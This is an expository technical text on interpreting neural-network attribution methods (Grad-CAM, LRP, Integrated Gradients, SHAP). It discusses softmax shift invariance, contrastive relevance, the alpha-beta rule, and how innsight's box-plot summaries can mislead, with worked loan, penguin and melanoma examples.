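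In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) built a network that exploits the problem and explained its predictions with Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method for convolutional networks, which process images as grids. Grad-CAM takes the grids of activations from a late layer, weights each one by the average gradient of the logit with respect to that grid, and adds them up. The result is a type of heatmap called a class activation map, or CAM.

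Lerma and Lucas modified VGG19, a standard image network, to add the same amount to every logit, equal to ten times the total activation in the top left corner of the last pooling layer. The probabilities stayed the same, but the Grad-CAM maps now highlighted the top left corner of the image, whether the class was "soccer ball" or "maze". Maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Further training would not undo the modification, because the training error depends only on the probabilities.

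This also limits the guarantee that Integrated Gradients gives equivalent networks the same attributions. The original and the altered VGG19 compute the same probabilities but different logits, so the guarantee holds only if the analyst explains the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas conclude in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) that Integrated Gradients has to use the probabilities.

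The altered VGG19 proves only that the problem is possible, since nobody trains a network like that on purpose. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found evidence of it in ordinary networks. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, they used LRP to explain three standard image networks. For each picture, they drew one map for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth for ten randomly chosen classes. The four maps were almost identical. Gu et al. attribute this to the ReLUs and pooling layers, which determine which pixels can receive any relevance, whatever the class. Their LRP rules also dropped most negative contributions, so other methods may separate the classes better.

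*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) applies the argument to the signs in class activation maps. Subtracting a large constant from every weight in the final layer lowers all logits by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. But weights that were positive become negative, and the regions they highlighted disappear from maps that show only positive values. Oh and Noh call this "sign collapse". The subtraction is another case of adding the same function to every logit.

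Their solution is to train a second final layer with a separate yes-or-no output for each class and to draw the maps from that layer. In a test that multiplies the image by its heatmap and measures how far the class score drops, the new layer reduced the average drop for Grad-CAM on one car data set from 56% to 10%, but increased it from 31% to 44% for the original CAM method on the same network and data. A more basic problem is that the new layer has its own weights and does not make the prediction, so its maps show where the network finds signs of the class but do not explain the original layer's decision.

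### Contrastive relevance

Another solution, which leaves the model unchanged, is to subtract a feature's relevance for one class from its relevance for another. Anything that both classes share cancels, leaving a contrastive relevance that concerns the choice between the two classes.

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, define this for heatmaps and call the result ContrastiveCAMs. They start from HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradient and activation separately at each position. If the network ends in a linear layer without a bias, the values in the HiResCAM map Aₖ for class k add up to the logit of class k. The contrastive map for class k against class k′, and the average over all K classes, are

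C(k, k′) = Aₖ − Aₖ′

Cₖ = Aₖ − (1/K) · Σₖ′ Aₖ′

Setpal and Liu prove that adding the same map M to the maps of all classes leaves the contrastive maps unchanged, because (Aₖ + M) − (Aₖ′ + M) = Aₖ − Aₖ′. They call this result uniqueness, but the contrastive maps still depend on the attribution method and on the baseline, if the method uses one.

The contrastive maps also determine the probability:

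pₖ = 1 / Σₖ′ exp(−S(k, k′))

Here S(k, k′) is the sum of all values in C(k, k′), which equals the difference between the two logits. The relevances of a single logit can't provide this because the probability also depends on the other logits. For the features in the examples above, the relevances for class 1 are:

| Feature | Logit of class 1 | Against class 2 | Against class 3 | Against the average |
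|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| C | −1 | +2 | +2 | +1.33 |

A's relevance becomes zero and C's becomes positive, which agrees with their effects on the probability. In the example with A and B, the contrasts for class 1 add up to 1 against class 2 and 2 against class 3, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or 0.67, as before.

*DiffGradCAM* (2025) had already applied a similar contrast to Grad-CAM. Its maps match those of Grad-CAM on ordinary networks and resist deliberate manipulation. Setpal and Liu object that Grad-CAM values do not add up to the logit and so lose the link to the probability.

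#### Choosing the rival classes

The average gives every class equal weight, including classes with almost no probability. Suppose classes 1 and 2 have logits of 0 and class 3 has a logit of −10, so that classes 1 and 2 each have a probability of about 0.5. A feature then adds 1 to the logit of class 1, 2 to that of class 2 and −6 to that of class 3. The average contribution is −1, so the contrastive relevance for class 1 against the average is +2. But the probability of class 1 falls to 0.27, because the feature adds more to the logit of class 2, the only other likely class. A feature can therefore have a positive contrast against the average and still lower the probability of the class. If the contributions simply add up, a positive contrast against every other class guarantees that the feature raised the probability.

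Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, made a related criticism of the contrastive version of LRP by Gu and his co-authors, which gives all rival classes the same weight. Iwana and his co-authors weight each rival by its probability instead. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, use the same weights for a range of methods that work back from the output. Their weighted contrast for the target class t is

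Rᵢ(t) − Σₛ αₛ · Rᵢ(s), with αₛ = pₛ / (1 − pₜ)

The sum runs over all classes s other than t, and the weights αₛ add up to one. In the example, class 2 has nearly all the weight and the result is 1 − 2 = −1, which has the correct sign.

These weights come from the softmax function. The gradient of the probability pₜ with respect to a feature is pₜ(1 − pₜ) times the weighted contrast of the logit gradients. For most gradient-based methods, explaining the probability therefore gives the same map as explaining the weighted contrast, apart from the scale. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the equivalent result for Grad-CAM.

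Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments. They slightly changed the pixels of ImageNet pictures in the direction given by each explanation and recorded the outputs of nine networks. Changes along the ordinary gradient raised the logit, while changes along the weighted contrast, or along a contrast with only the strongest competing class, raised the probability and the accuracy. A contrast with the mean of the other classes had a similar effect to the ordinary gradient, which is further evidence against averaging over a thousand classes.

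Another experiment used a network that distinguishes 200 species of birds. Eriksson and his co-authors selected photographs in which the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1. They then kept only the regions with positive relevance, or only those with negative relevance, and blurred the rest. The table shows how this changed each species' share of the two species' combined probability, with Grad-CAM as the method:

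| Species explained | Share in the original photograph | Positive regions kept: logit | Positive regions kept: weighted contrast | Negative regions kept: logit | Negative regions kept: weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Second most probable | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

In the second row, keeping only the regions with negative relevance for the logit raised the species' share from 0.29 to 0.40, although the ordinary reading is that these regions count against the species. When the regions kept were those with negative relevance for the weighted contrast, the share fell to 0.20. The test favours the contrast, because it measures the balance between two classes and uses only photographs with a strong competing class. The contrast's advantage may be smaller when one class is far ahead of all others.

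Wang and Wang claimed that ordinary maps have much larger positive than negative areas, but Eriksson and his co-authors found the opposite in all the Grad-CAM maps they selected. This may be because Wang and Wang do not describe how they drew their heatmaps. Eriksson and his co-authors also had to correct an equation in the original paper and its stated limit on the pixel changes. The numerical results are therefore better supported than the claim about how the maps look.

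#### Waterbirds

Setpal and Liu use contrastive relevance to train networks that rely less on the background. One of their data sets, Waterbirds, has two classes, waterbirds and landbirds. In the training pictures, every waterbird appears by water and every landbird on land. Some test pictures reverse this.

Setpal and Liu measured how much of the total absolute contrastive relevance lay outside the bird. For a network with standard training, it was 46%. This network classified 98.7% of the usual combinations correctly but only 41.7% of the reversed ones, worse than guessing. They then changed the training objective to penalise contrastive relevance in the background. The share of relevance outside the bird fell to 13%. Accuracy on the reversed pictures rose to 73.3%, while accuracy on the usual ones fell to 94.4%. With maps of twice the resolution, accuracy on the reversed pictures rose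 from 38.4% to 79.1%.

The fall in background relevance is unsurprising because the new objective penalises it. The higher accuracy on reversed pictures is better evidence that the network had relied on the background and now does so less. But the Waterbirds results can't show that contrastive maps are better than ordinary ones. Setpal and Liu point out that HiResCAM and ContrastiveCAM coincide on this two-class task, so the improvement must come from the new training objective.

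A data set with many classes is a better test of the contrast. On ImageNet pictures with replaced backgrounds, the new objective raised accuracy from 74.8% to 75.8%. Two older training methods that use ordinary heatmaps reached 73.8% and 74.8%. Setpal and Liu suspect that such methods can fall behind standard training because of the shared shift in ordinary heatmaps. But with the finer maps, both older methods beat standard training (75.2% and 75.8% against 74.7%), so the shift can't be the whole explanation.

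### When a single logit is enough

The shift argument applies only to classifiers that use softmax. The lender's model has a single logit z, which the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns into a probability. This logit already compares "default" with "no default", whose logit stays at zero. Adding any nonzero amount to z changes the probability, and a positive contribution always raises it. Setpal and Liu therefore describe the logit of such a model as intrinsically contrastive.

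Other classifiers have a separate sigmoid for each class, often because one photograph can belong to several classes at once. Each logit alone determines the probability of its class, and raising all logits by the same amount raises all the probabilities. Koenen and Wright's penguin network has sigmoid outputs, so a positive relevance for "Adelie" counts towards the Adelie output. An analyst should therefore check the model's last layer before deciding whether the relevances need a contrast.

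Explaining logits can also be useful in a softmax classifier. An analyst may want to know where a picture shows signs of a dog, whether or not it also shows signs of a cat. Explaining the contrast between two breeds of dog would leave out most of the features that identify the animal as a dog. Lerma and Lucas acknowledge that methods like Grad-CAM locate objects well, but add that locating an object does not necessarily explain the output.

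Oh and Noh's results partly support this. They measured how often the network predicted the right class and its heatmap also located the object. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM maps from the original softmax logits scored slightly higher than maps from the new layer for two of three networks (41.1% against 40.3%, and 34.6% against 33.7%). For the third, maps from the new layer scored clearly higher (44.7% against 37.0%).

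Contrastive maps can also fail where one would expect a clear result. Iwana and his co-authors show poor maps for objects that fill the picture and for objects that take up only a small part of it, such as chocolate sauce on a dessert. For the small objects, the relevance of the other classes overwhelms that of the target.

Explaining the probability directly also causes a problem when an analyst compares many instances, because its gradient contains the factor pₜ(1 − pₜ). This factor is 0.25 for a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 for a probability of 0.99. With Gradient×Input, confident predictions therefore tend to have very small relevances and contribute little to an average over the test set. The gradient of a contrast between logits doesn't contain this factor.

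Both kinds of relevance are useful, but for different questions, so a plot should state which output it explains and, if it shows a contrast, which rival classes are included. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) count the choice of output among the factors that make comparisons between attribution methods unreliable.

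### The sign is not the direction of the effect

Even when the logit is the right output to explain, a negative relevance does not mean that increasing the feature would lower the logit. In a linear model with the average as baseline, the relevance of a feature is

R = b(x − mean)

The coefficient b gives the direction of the effect. The sign of R also depends on whether the value lies above or below the average:

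| | Value above the average | Value below the average |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing the feature raises the logit (b > 0) | Positive relevance | Negative relevance |
| Increasing the feature lowers the logit (b < 0) | Negative relevance | Positive relevance |

Ana, the loan applicant with no missed payments, has a relevance of −1.8 for that feature when measured from the average of two. This means that missing fewer payments than average lowered Ana's logit for default by 1.8. One missed payment would raise the logit by 0.9, but the relevance would still be negative, at −0.9.

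The bicycle example has the same pattern. The relevance of temperature is negative for each of the first six days in the data. The first day's relevance is negative because that day was colder than average, but someone who saw only these six days might conclude that warmth discourages cycling.

In a nonlinear model, an analyst who knows a feature's relevance, value and baseline may still be unable to tell whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. The relevance depends on the model's behaviour between the baseline and the instance, while the effect of a further increase depends on its behaviour at the instance. For example, if the output rises from the baseline and levels off before the instance, Integrated Gradients gives the feature a positive relevance, although increasing it further would not change the output. To find the direction of the effect, the analyst can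 look at the gradient at the instance or change the value and run the model again.

The sign also doesn't show whether high values of the feature are more common in the class, because a model can use a feature just to cancel noise in another one (a suppressor variable).

### How LRP's alpha-beta rule reweights the signs

With some methods, the balance between positive and negative relevances also depends on a setting that the analyst chooses. Under the basic LRP rule, relevances can become very large when a unit's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the rule divides by their sum. The alpha-beta rule avoids this by dividing the positive and the negative contributions separately:

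Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ α · (xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β · (xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / zⱼ⁻ ] · Rⱼ, with α + β = 1

The superscript ⁺ keeps a number if it is positive and otherwise replaces it with zero, and ⁻ does the same for negative numbers. zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the sums of the positive and negative contributions to unit j, including its bias.

If a unit has no bias and receives +5 from one feature and −3 from another, the sum is 2, and the unit has a relevance of 2 to pass on.

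| Rule | Feature that contributed +5 | Feature that contributed −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | +5 | −3 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | +4 | −2 |
| α = 1.5, β = −0.5 | +3 | −1 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | +2 | 0 |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | +1 | +1 |

Every row adds up to 2, so completeness can't be used to choose the right setting. The alpha-beta rows would also be the same if the contributions were +3 and −1, because α and β alone determine how much relevance the positive and negative contributions receive. With α = 1, the rule never passes relevance to a negative contribution. Gu and his co-authors used essentially this setting in most layers when they obtained nearly identical maps for different classes.

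The last row is the most misleading, because the feature that lowered the sum receives a positive relevance. The default α for this rule in innsight is 0.5, so anyone who selects the rule without setting α can get a positive relevance for a feature that counted against the class. Packages also differ in how they assign the bias to the positive and negative totals. Koenen and Wright found that this caused clear discrepancies between innsight and the Python package innvestigate.

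### Reading the melanoma example again

Koenen and Wright's largest example involves all of these questions. They trained a network to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from a photograph of a skin lesion together with the patient's age, sex and the location of the lesion. The network has a single sigmoid output for "malignant", so its logit needs no contrast. They explained three predictions with LRP, using the alpha-beta rule with α = 1.5 in the convolutional layers of the image part. The plot has a separate panel for each patient's photograph and another for the patient's other data, and each panel shows the sum of its relevances:

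| Patient and lesion | Probability of malignancy | Logit | Sum for the photograph | Sum for the other data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 65, malignant | 0.878 | +1.98 | +2.05 | +0.74 | +2.79 |
| Man, 40, benign | 0.0005 | −7.62 | −4.36 | +0.07 | −4.29 |
| Woman, 90, malignant | 0.475 | −0.10 | +0.03 | +1.15 | +1.18 |

For the 40-year-old man, Koenen and Wright write that the location of the lesion "seems to contribute a large positive effect". The bar for the location looks large, but the axis of its panel is labeled only from −0.02 to 0.04. The relevances in the panel sum to about 0.07, while the logit is −7.62. Taken at face value, removing 0.07 from the logit would lower the probability of malignancy from 0.049% to 0.046%. The location is important only in comparison with the man's age and sex, and none of the three contributed much to the prediction.

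The plot gives this impression because innsight scales each panel separately by default. Koenen and Wright have a good reason for this, because the photograph has about 150,000 input values and the other data only ten, so on a common scale the relevance of each pixel would be invisible. But with separate scales, a reader can't compare bar lengths or colour strengths between panels. A reader can compare the printed sums instead, and Koenen and Wright use them to point out that most of the relevance for the first two patients comes from the photograph.

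The totals are a reason for more caution. For the 40-year-old man, the sum of the relevances differs from the logit by 3.3, which is about 50 times the total relevance of all his non-image data. Koenen and Wright expected a gap because the biases absorb relevance in LRP. For the 90-year-old woman, the total is positive although the logit is slightly negative. With gaps of this size, a relevance of a few hundredths is too small to support any statement about the location.

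The colours in the photographs also depend partly on α. When a unit's sum is positive, an α of 1.5 favours the positive contributions to it. If the unit has a negative relevance, these favoured contributions become negative too. The colour scale runs from −0.00004 to 0.00052 for the 65-year-old woman and from −0.0017 to 0.0001 for the 40-year-old man. The maps may therefore be one-sided partly because of the rule, as well as because of the lesions. Recomputing them with a different α would show how much the rule contributes.

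## How relevance maps become a box plot

A box plot of relevances reduces each column of the relevance table to a few numbers. To draw one, an analyst has to choose the instances, the class output, the statistic and the scale, and decide whether to keep the plus and minus signs. Plotting software has a default for each of these choices, so an analyst can easily make them all without noticing.

The R package innsight draws both kinds of plot from the same results. Its function plot() shows single instances, and plot_global() summarises many. For tabular data, plot_global() draws box plots. The function was originally called boxplot(), but BIPS, the Bremen research institute behind the package, renamed it because the name did not suit images. The old name still works, but gives a warning for image data.

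Koenen (2025), in *Get the Insights of Your Neural Network*, documents the defaults of version 0.3.2:

| Choice | plot() | plot_global() or boxplot() |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | The first one | All instances with computed relevances |
| Class output | The first one with computed relevances | The same |
| Signs | Kept | Removed, by taking absolute values |
| Tabular data | One bar per feature | One box per feature |
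| Images | Heatmap of one image | Heatmap of each pixel's median |
| Additional information | Prediction, sum of the relevances and the sum they should reach | On request, a red line for one instance |

Both functions explain the logit by default because, according to the introductory guide to innsight, sigmoid and softmax have small gradients far from zero. The package's website describes newer functions that return only raw numbers by default, but innsight can convert the numbers into a form that works with both plots.

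### Two penguins, bar by bar

Koenen and Wright's penguin example shows how the two plots relate. Their data contain the bill length, bill depth, flipper length and body mass of 342 penguins with complete measurements. They standardised the measurements, trained the network on a random 75% of the birds and kept the other 86 as the test set. The network has one hidden layer of 128 units and a separate sigmoid output for each species. It has 1,027 weights and biases, about four for every bird in the training set.

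To explain the predictions, they used Integrated Gradients with the average of the test set as the baseline. Each relevance therefore compares a bird with an average penguin that belongs to no species. They then called plot() for one Adelie and one Gentoo penguin and for the classes "Adelie" and "Gentoo", which gives four panels with four bars each. The panels that match each bird with its own species contain these numbers:

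| Bird and class | Output of the network | Sum of the relevances | Logit minus baseline logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelie penguin, class "Adelie" | 1.00 | 35.34 | 36.44 |
| Gentoo penguin, class "Gentoo" | 1.00 | 90.29 | 92.25 |

In the two panels that match a bird with the other species, the output is 0.00 and the relevances sum to −54.47 and −69.71. All four sums differ from their targets by 1% to 3%, because innsight approximates the integral with only 50 points by default.

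Koenen and Wright use the sign of each bar to tell whether a feature counts for or against a species. The Adelie penguin's bill length has a large positive relevance for "Adelie", and its flipper length has a strongly negative one for "Gentoo". For the Gentoo penguin, bill depth counts heavily towards "Gentoo" and against "Adelie". The vertical axis is labelled from −25 to 25 for the Adelie penguin and from −60 to 60 for the Gentoo penguin, so bars of the same length do not stand for the same relevance.

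Two birds can have very different relevances and practically the same output, because the output rounds to 1.00 once the logit reaches about 5.3, while the relevances here run into the tens. Likewise, a tall box in a box plot can reflect differences between logits that are all high enough to give an output of 1.00 after rounding.

### The same network as a box plot

Koenen and Wright then called boxplot() for the same two classes, using all 86 test birds and marking the Adelie penguin's values in red. For "Gentoo", bill depth and flipper length were the most important features, and bill length mattered less. Koenen and Wright conclude from the other boxes that bill length and bill depth matter most for "Adelie".

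The label "Adelie" refers to the network's output, not to the species of the birds in the plot. Adelie penguins make up 151 of the 342 birds in the data, so if the random test set has a similar mix, more than half of the values in each "Adelie" box come from Chinstrap and Gentoo penguins.

The average measurements of the three species suggest what this does to the boxes. The table shows how far each species lies from the average of all the birds:

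| | Adelie | Chinstrap | Gentoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill length | −5.1 mm | +4.9 mm | +3.6 mm |
| Bill depth | +1.2 mm | +1.3 mm | −2.2 mm |

Suppose the network's score for "Adelie" falls as bills get longer and rises as they get deeper. Bill length then counts in favour of "Adelie" for a typical Adelie penguin and about equally strongly against it for a typical Chinstrap penguin, so both values land in the same part of the box once their signs are removed. Bill depth counts against "Adelie" mainly for Gentoo penguins, whose bill depth is almost twice as far from the average as that of Adelie penguins. The upper part of the box for bill depth may therefore consist largely of Gentoo penguins. This could explain why bill depth was less relevant for the Adelie penguin with the red line than for the test set as a whole.

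The plot alone shows that bill length and bill depth typically receive the largest shares of the "Adelie" score, positive or negative, when the average test penguin is the baseline. Koenen and Wright make the broader claim that these features strongly influence the class. That is a claim about what would happen to the score if a bird's bill were different, and nobody varied the bill measurements to produce this plot. The boxes also don't show whether long bills count for or against "Adelie", which is probably the first thing a reader would want to know.

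To get the direction from the same results, an analyst can set `preprocess_FUN` to `identity`, which keeps the signs, and use `data_idx` to restrict the plot to chosen instances, such as the Adelie penguins. With one signed plot per species, a reader can see which features push the network towards the Adelie class for Adelie penguins and which push it away from that class for the other species. All these plots should use the same baseline.

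### Why signed averages cancel

Koenen justifies the absolute values by noting that "positive and negative values often cancel each other out". In some common cases, they have to.

Take a linear score with the average of the explained instances as the baseline. The relevance of a feature for instance i is b(xᵢ − mean), so its average over all n instances is

(1/n) Σᵢ b(xᵢ − mean) = b(mean − mean) = 0

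This holds for every feature, whatever its coefficient. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the relevances of missed payments (−1.8, −0.9 and +2.7) add up to zero, and so do those of income. A bar chart of the signed averages would be empty, as if the lender's model used neither feature.

SHAP has a similar property for nonlinear models when the explained instances also serve as the background, the set of data points used as the baseline. By completeness, the average relevances of all the features add up to the average output over the explained instances minus the average output over the background. The two averages are equal here, so the sum is zero.

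The average is zero for each feature separately. The SHAP relevance of an instance x is the average of its comparisons with every background instance. When SHAP compares x with another instance y, it switches the features one at a time from the values of y to those of x, and when it compares y with x, it switches them back. Every step in one direction reverses a step in the other, and all orders count equally, so a feature's contribution to the second comparison is minus its contribution to the first. If both sets are the same, each comparison occurs once in each direction and the contributions cancel. The same is true of Expected Gradients, because reversing the straight line between two instances reverses the sign of each relevance. Software usually estimates these values from a sample of the background, so in practice the averages will be close to zero but not exact.

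Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, object that the mixtures in ordinary SHAP, called marginal, can be impossible, such as a person who has never married and is also a husband. They use conditional SHAP instead, which defines the model's output for a set S of known features as the average output over instances that share those feature values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

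Signed averages cancel here too, for a simpler reason. Averaging v(S) over all instances means averaging the group averages, weighted by group size, which always gives the overall average output. Adding a feature to S therefore leaves the average of v(S) unchanged, so every feature has an average relevance of zero. As Sarpong and Commey note, marginal and conditional SHAP agree only if the features are independent. They can divide a single prediction very differently, but the difference disappears in a signed average over the whole data set.

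The cancellation is not exact in the penguin example. With one average bird as the baseline, the feature averages add up to the network's average logit minus its logit for the average bird. These two logits usually differ in a nonlinear network.

#### What the signs would have shown

Only averages have to cancel. The median of signed relevances can be well away from zero, as the nine loan applicants show. Measured from their average of 1.67 missed payments, the relevances are:

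| Missed payments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of applicants | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Signed relevance | −1.5 | −0.6 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +3.9 |
| Absolute relevance | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.9 |

The signed box runs from −1.5 to 0.3 with a median of −0.6. The median is negative because one applicant with six missed payments raises the average, so most applicants fall below it. Each missed payment adds 0.9 to the logit, but a reader could easily take the negative median to mean that missed payments lower the predicted risk of default.

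The absolute box runs from 0.6 to 1.5 with a median of 1.2, so it correctly shows that the feature matters for most applicants. But it puts the three applicants with no missed payments, at 1.5, above the applicant with three missed payments, at 1.2, without showing that the payment record lowered the logit for the first group and raised it for the other applicant.

#### When a signed average is useful

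Signed averages stop cancelling when the explained instances are not the background. In their bicycle example, Koenen and Wright explained only the first 20 days in the data but drew the baseline days from the entire data set. They print the relevances for the first six days, which are all in January. Converted to bicycles, the averages are:

| Feature | Signed average | Average absolute value |
|---|---|---|
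| Temperature | −2,203 | 2,203 |
| Humidity | +320 | 654 |
| Working day | +269 | 282 |
| Wind speed | −46 | 183 |
| Holiday | −27 | 78 |
| Total | −1,687 | 3,400 |

The signed averages explain how these six days differ from the rest of the data. On average, the network predicted 1,687 fewer rentals for them than for the baseline days, and the cold accounts for more than the whole difference. Signed averages keep the completeness property, so they add up to this difference. The absolute values add up to 3,400, which does not correspond to anything the network predicted.

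For temperature, the signed and absolute averages have the same size because the relevance was negative on all six days. For wind speed, the signed average is only a quarter of the absolute one because the wind raised the prediction on some days and lowered it on others. An analyst who wants to explain a subgroup, such as the applicants from one region, can therefore learn more from signed averages measured against the whole population than from absolute values alone.

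### Averaging towards the true class

Frye et al. keep the signs of the relevances without having them all cancel. They take each instance's relevances for its true class and average them over the data set. The explained output then depends on the instance's true class, so the cancellation argument no longer applies. A positive value means that the feature, on average, moves the model towards the correct answer.

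The lender's model shows how this works. It has only two classes, so a relevance for "default" counts as the same amount against "no default". Suppose Ana and Ben repaid their loans and Cleo defaulted:

| | Ana (repaid) | Ben (repaid) | Cleo (defaulted) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, for "default" | −1.8 | −0.9 | +2.7 | 0 |
| Missed payments, for the true class | +1.8 | +0.9 | +2.7 | +1.8 |
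| Income, for "default" | +1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Income, for the true class | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

Missed payments moved all three predictions in the right direction. Income moved two of them in the wrong direction, because Ana repaid on a low income and Cleo defaulted on a high one. If Ben had defaulted too, the average for missed payments would fall to +1.2, although the model and its predictions would be the same.

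Frye and his co-authors apply this to predicted probabilities, where the total has a convenient interpretation. The averages of all the features add up to

(average probability of the true class) − (the same average if the model sees a random other instance)

The first term is the accuracy of a classifier that picks its answer at random according to the predicted probabilities. If the true class always had a probability of 0.8, this classifier would be right 80% of the time. The usual method, picking the most probable class, would be right every time, so the two accuracies can differ considerably. The second term is the accuracy when the model is given no information about the instance. Each feature's average is its share of the difference between the two terms.

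Frye and colleagues tested the approach on a neural network that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. About 76% of people belong to one class and 24% to the other, so guessing in these proportions is right about 64% of the time. Only the accuracy above this level is divided among the features, so even a few percentage points are substantial.

The result depended on how Frye and his co-authors treated absent features. With marginal SHAP, marital status had a larger share than relationship, a feature with values such as "husband". With conditional SHAP, the two had equal shares because they are so closely correlated. Sex had a relatively small share here. The researchers then let age, sex, native country and race enter the calculation before all the other features, reasoning that these four come first causally. Sex now had the largest share, at about three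 percentage points of accuracy, because it was also credited for the information it gives about features such as occupation and marital status.

SAGE, which Ian Covert, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2020, instead divides the reduction in the model's loss among the features. The loss is a measure of error, for example the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class. SAGE uses the Shapley formula to divide the difference between the loss without any features and the loss with all of them. A feature that makes the predictions worse gets a negative value.

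The two measures differ most for confident mistakes. If a feature lowers the probability of the true class from 0.5 to 0.01, Frye's measure of accuracy falls by 0.49 for that prediction. The logarithmic loss rises from 0.69 to 4.61, so a few such cases can outweigh many small improvements in SAGE.

Both measures need the true labels and describe how useful a feature is to the model on a particular data set, which can differ greatly from how much the model uses the feature. Suppose a network has learned to rely on a feature that was related to the class only by chance in the training data. On the test set, the feature will move predictions in the wrong direction about as often as in the right one. Its true-class average will be close to zero, but its box of absolute relevances can still be one of the tallest in the plot.

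### Rare features and common ones

Absolute values prevent cancellation, but an average or median of them still depends on how common a feature is. The effect is easy to calculate for a yes/no feature in a linear score. Let p be the proportion of instances with the feature and b its coefficient. With the average as the baseline, an instance that has the feature gets a relevance of b(1 − p), and one that doesn't gets −bp. The average absolute relevance is therefore

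p · |b|(1 − p) + (1 − p) · |b|p = 2p(1 − p)|b|

Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants and adds two such features to the model. Ten have gone bankrupt before, which adds 5 to the logit for default. Half rent their home, which adds 0.5.

| | Previous bankruptcy | Rents home |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient b | 5 | 0.5 |
| Proportion p | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Relevance if present | +4.95 | +0.25 |
| Relevance if absent | −0.05 | −0.25 |
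| Average absolute relevance | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Average squared relevance | 0.25 | 0.06 |

In a bar chart of average absolute relevance, renting ranks above bankruptcy, at 0.25 versus 0.10. Yet for an applicant whose predicted probability of default would otherwise be 50%, a bankruptcy raises it to over 99%, while renting raises it to 62%. The chart correctly describes how much each feature contributes to a typical prediction, but it is a poor guide to how bankruptcy affects the prediction for an applicant who has been bankrupt.

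In innsight's default plot, the boxes for both features collapse into lines. For bankruptcy, 990 of the 1,000 absolute values are 0.05, so the line is at that height. The other ten are all 4.95, so they overlap and look like a single point. For renting, all 1,000 absolute values are 0.25, so the plot shows only a line. Renting's median is five times bankruptcy's, while its average is only about 2.5 times as large.

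With signed relevances, the box for bankruptcy is a line at −0.05 with the same isolated point at 4.95. The box for renting runs from −0.25 to 0.25. Its median is zero, halfway between the two groups, although no applicant has a relevance of zero.

The plot could look the same even if more applicants had been bankrupt. As long as fewer than a quarter of the applicants have the feature, the box covers only those who don't. If 20% had been bankrupt, the absolute values would be 4 for them and 1 for everyone else. The box would still be a line, at 1, and the 200 bankrupt applicants would still appear as one point.

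Squaring the relevances before averaging puts bankruptcy first, by 0.25 to 0.06. Koenen offers squared values as an option in plot_global() "to weight the outliers higher". Squaring does this in an average, but not in the median and quartiles of a box plot. It keeps the absolute values in the same order, so the median of the squares is essentially the square of the median, and the features keep their ranking. Only the spacing changes, so outlying points look more distant. An analyst who wants rare, strong effects to count for more should also replace the median with a statistic such as the mean.

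### Medians of images

For images, plot_global() draws the median of each pixel's absolute relevances by default. The median can be misleading when objects appear anywhere in a photograph. Suppose a network recognises dogs well, and a pixel falls on a dog in 40% of the pictures. If its absolute relevance is 1 in those pictures and 0 in the rest, its median is 0. If the dogs are spread evenly over the pictures, this may be true of every pixel, and the summary heatmap will be blank even though each individual heatmap outlines a dog. The mean would be 0.4 at every pixel, which is not much more helpful.

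Koenen and Wright explain that methods that assign one global importance to each variable are generally unsuitable for images, because the importance of a pixel depends more on its neighbours, which vary from image to image, than on its exact position. A median heatmap makes more sense for images in which each position has a fixed meaning, such as brain scans aligned to a common template. In the interactive version of the plot, users can select another quantile with a slider. The 90th percentile of the pixel in the example is 1, so selecting that percentile would reveal pixels that matter only in a minority of images.

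Colour images need one more summary step because each pixel has separate relevances for its red, green and blue values. By default, innsight adds the three together. This keeps the total correct, but relevances of +3, −2 and −1 add up to zero, so the pixel appears to have no relevance. Users can instead choose the norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, which is about 3.7 here and shows the strength of the relevance but not its sign.

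### Bar charts, box plots, violin plots and beeswarm plots

Box plots are one of four common ways to draw a column of relevances. A bar chart shows a single number per feature, usually the average absolute value. A violin plot draws a smoothed outline that is wider where more values lie. A beeswarm plot draws one dot per instance at its signed relevance and moves dots sideways where they would overlap. The SHAP library colours the dots by feature value, usually from blue for low to red for high.

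The two features in the lender's extended model would look very different in these plots:

| Plot | Previous bankruptcy | Rents home |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart of average absolute values | Bar of 0.10 | Bar of 0.25 |
| Box plot of absolute values | Line at 0.05, one visible point at 4.95 | Line at 0.25 |
| Box plot of signed values | Line at −0.05, one visible point at 4.95 | Box from −0.25 to 0.25 |
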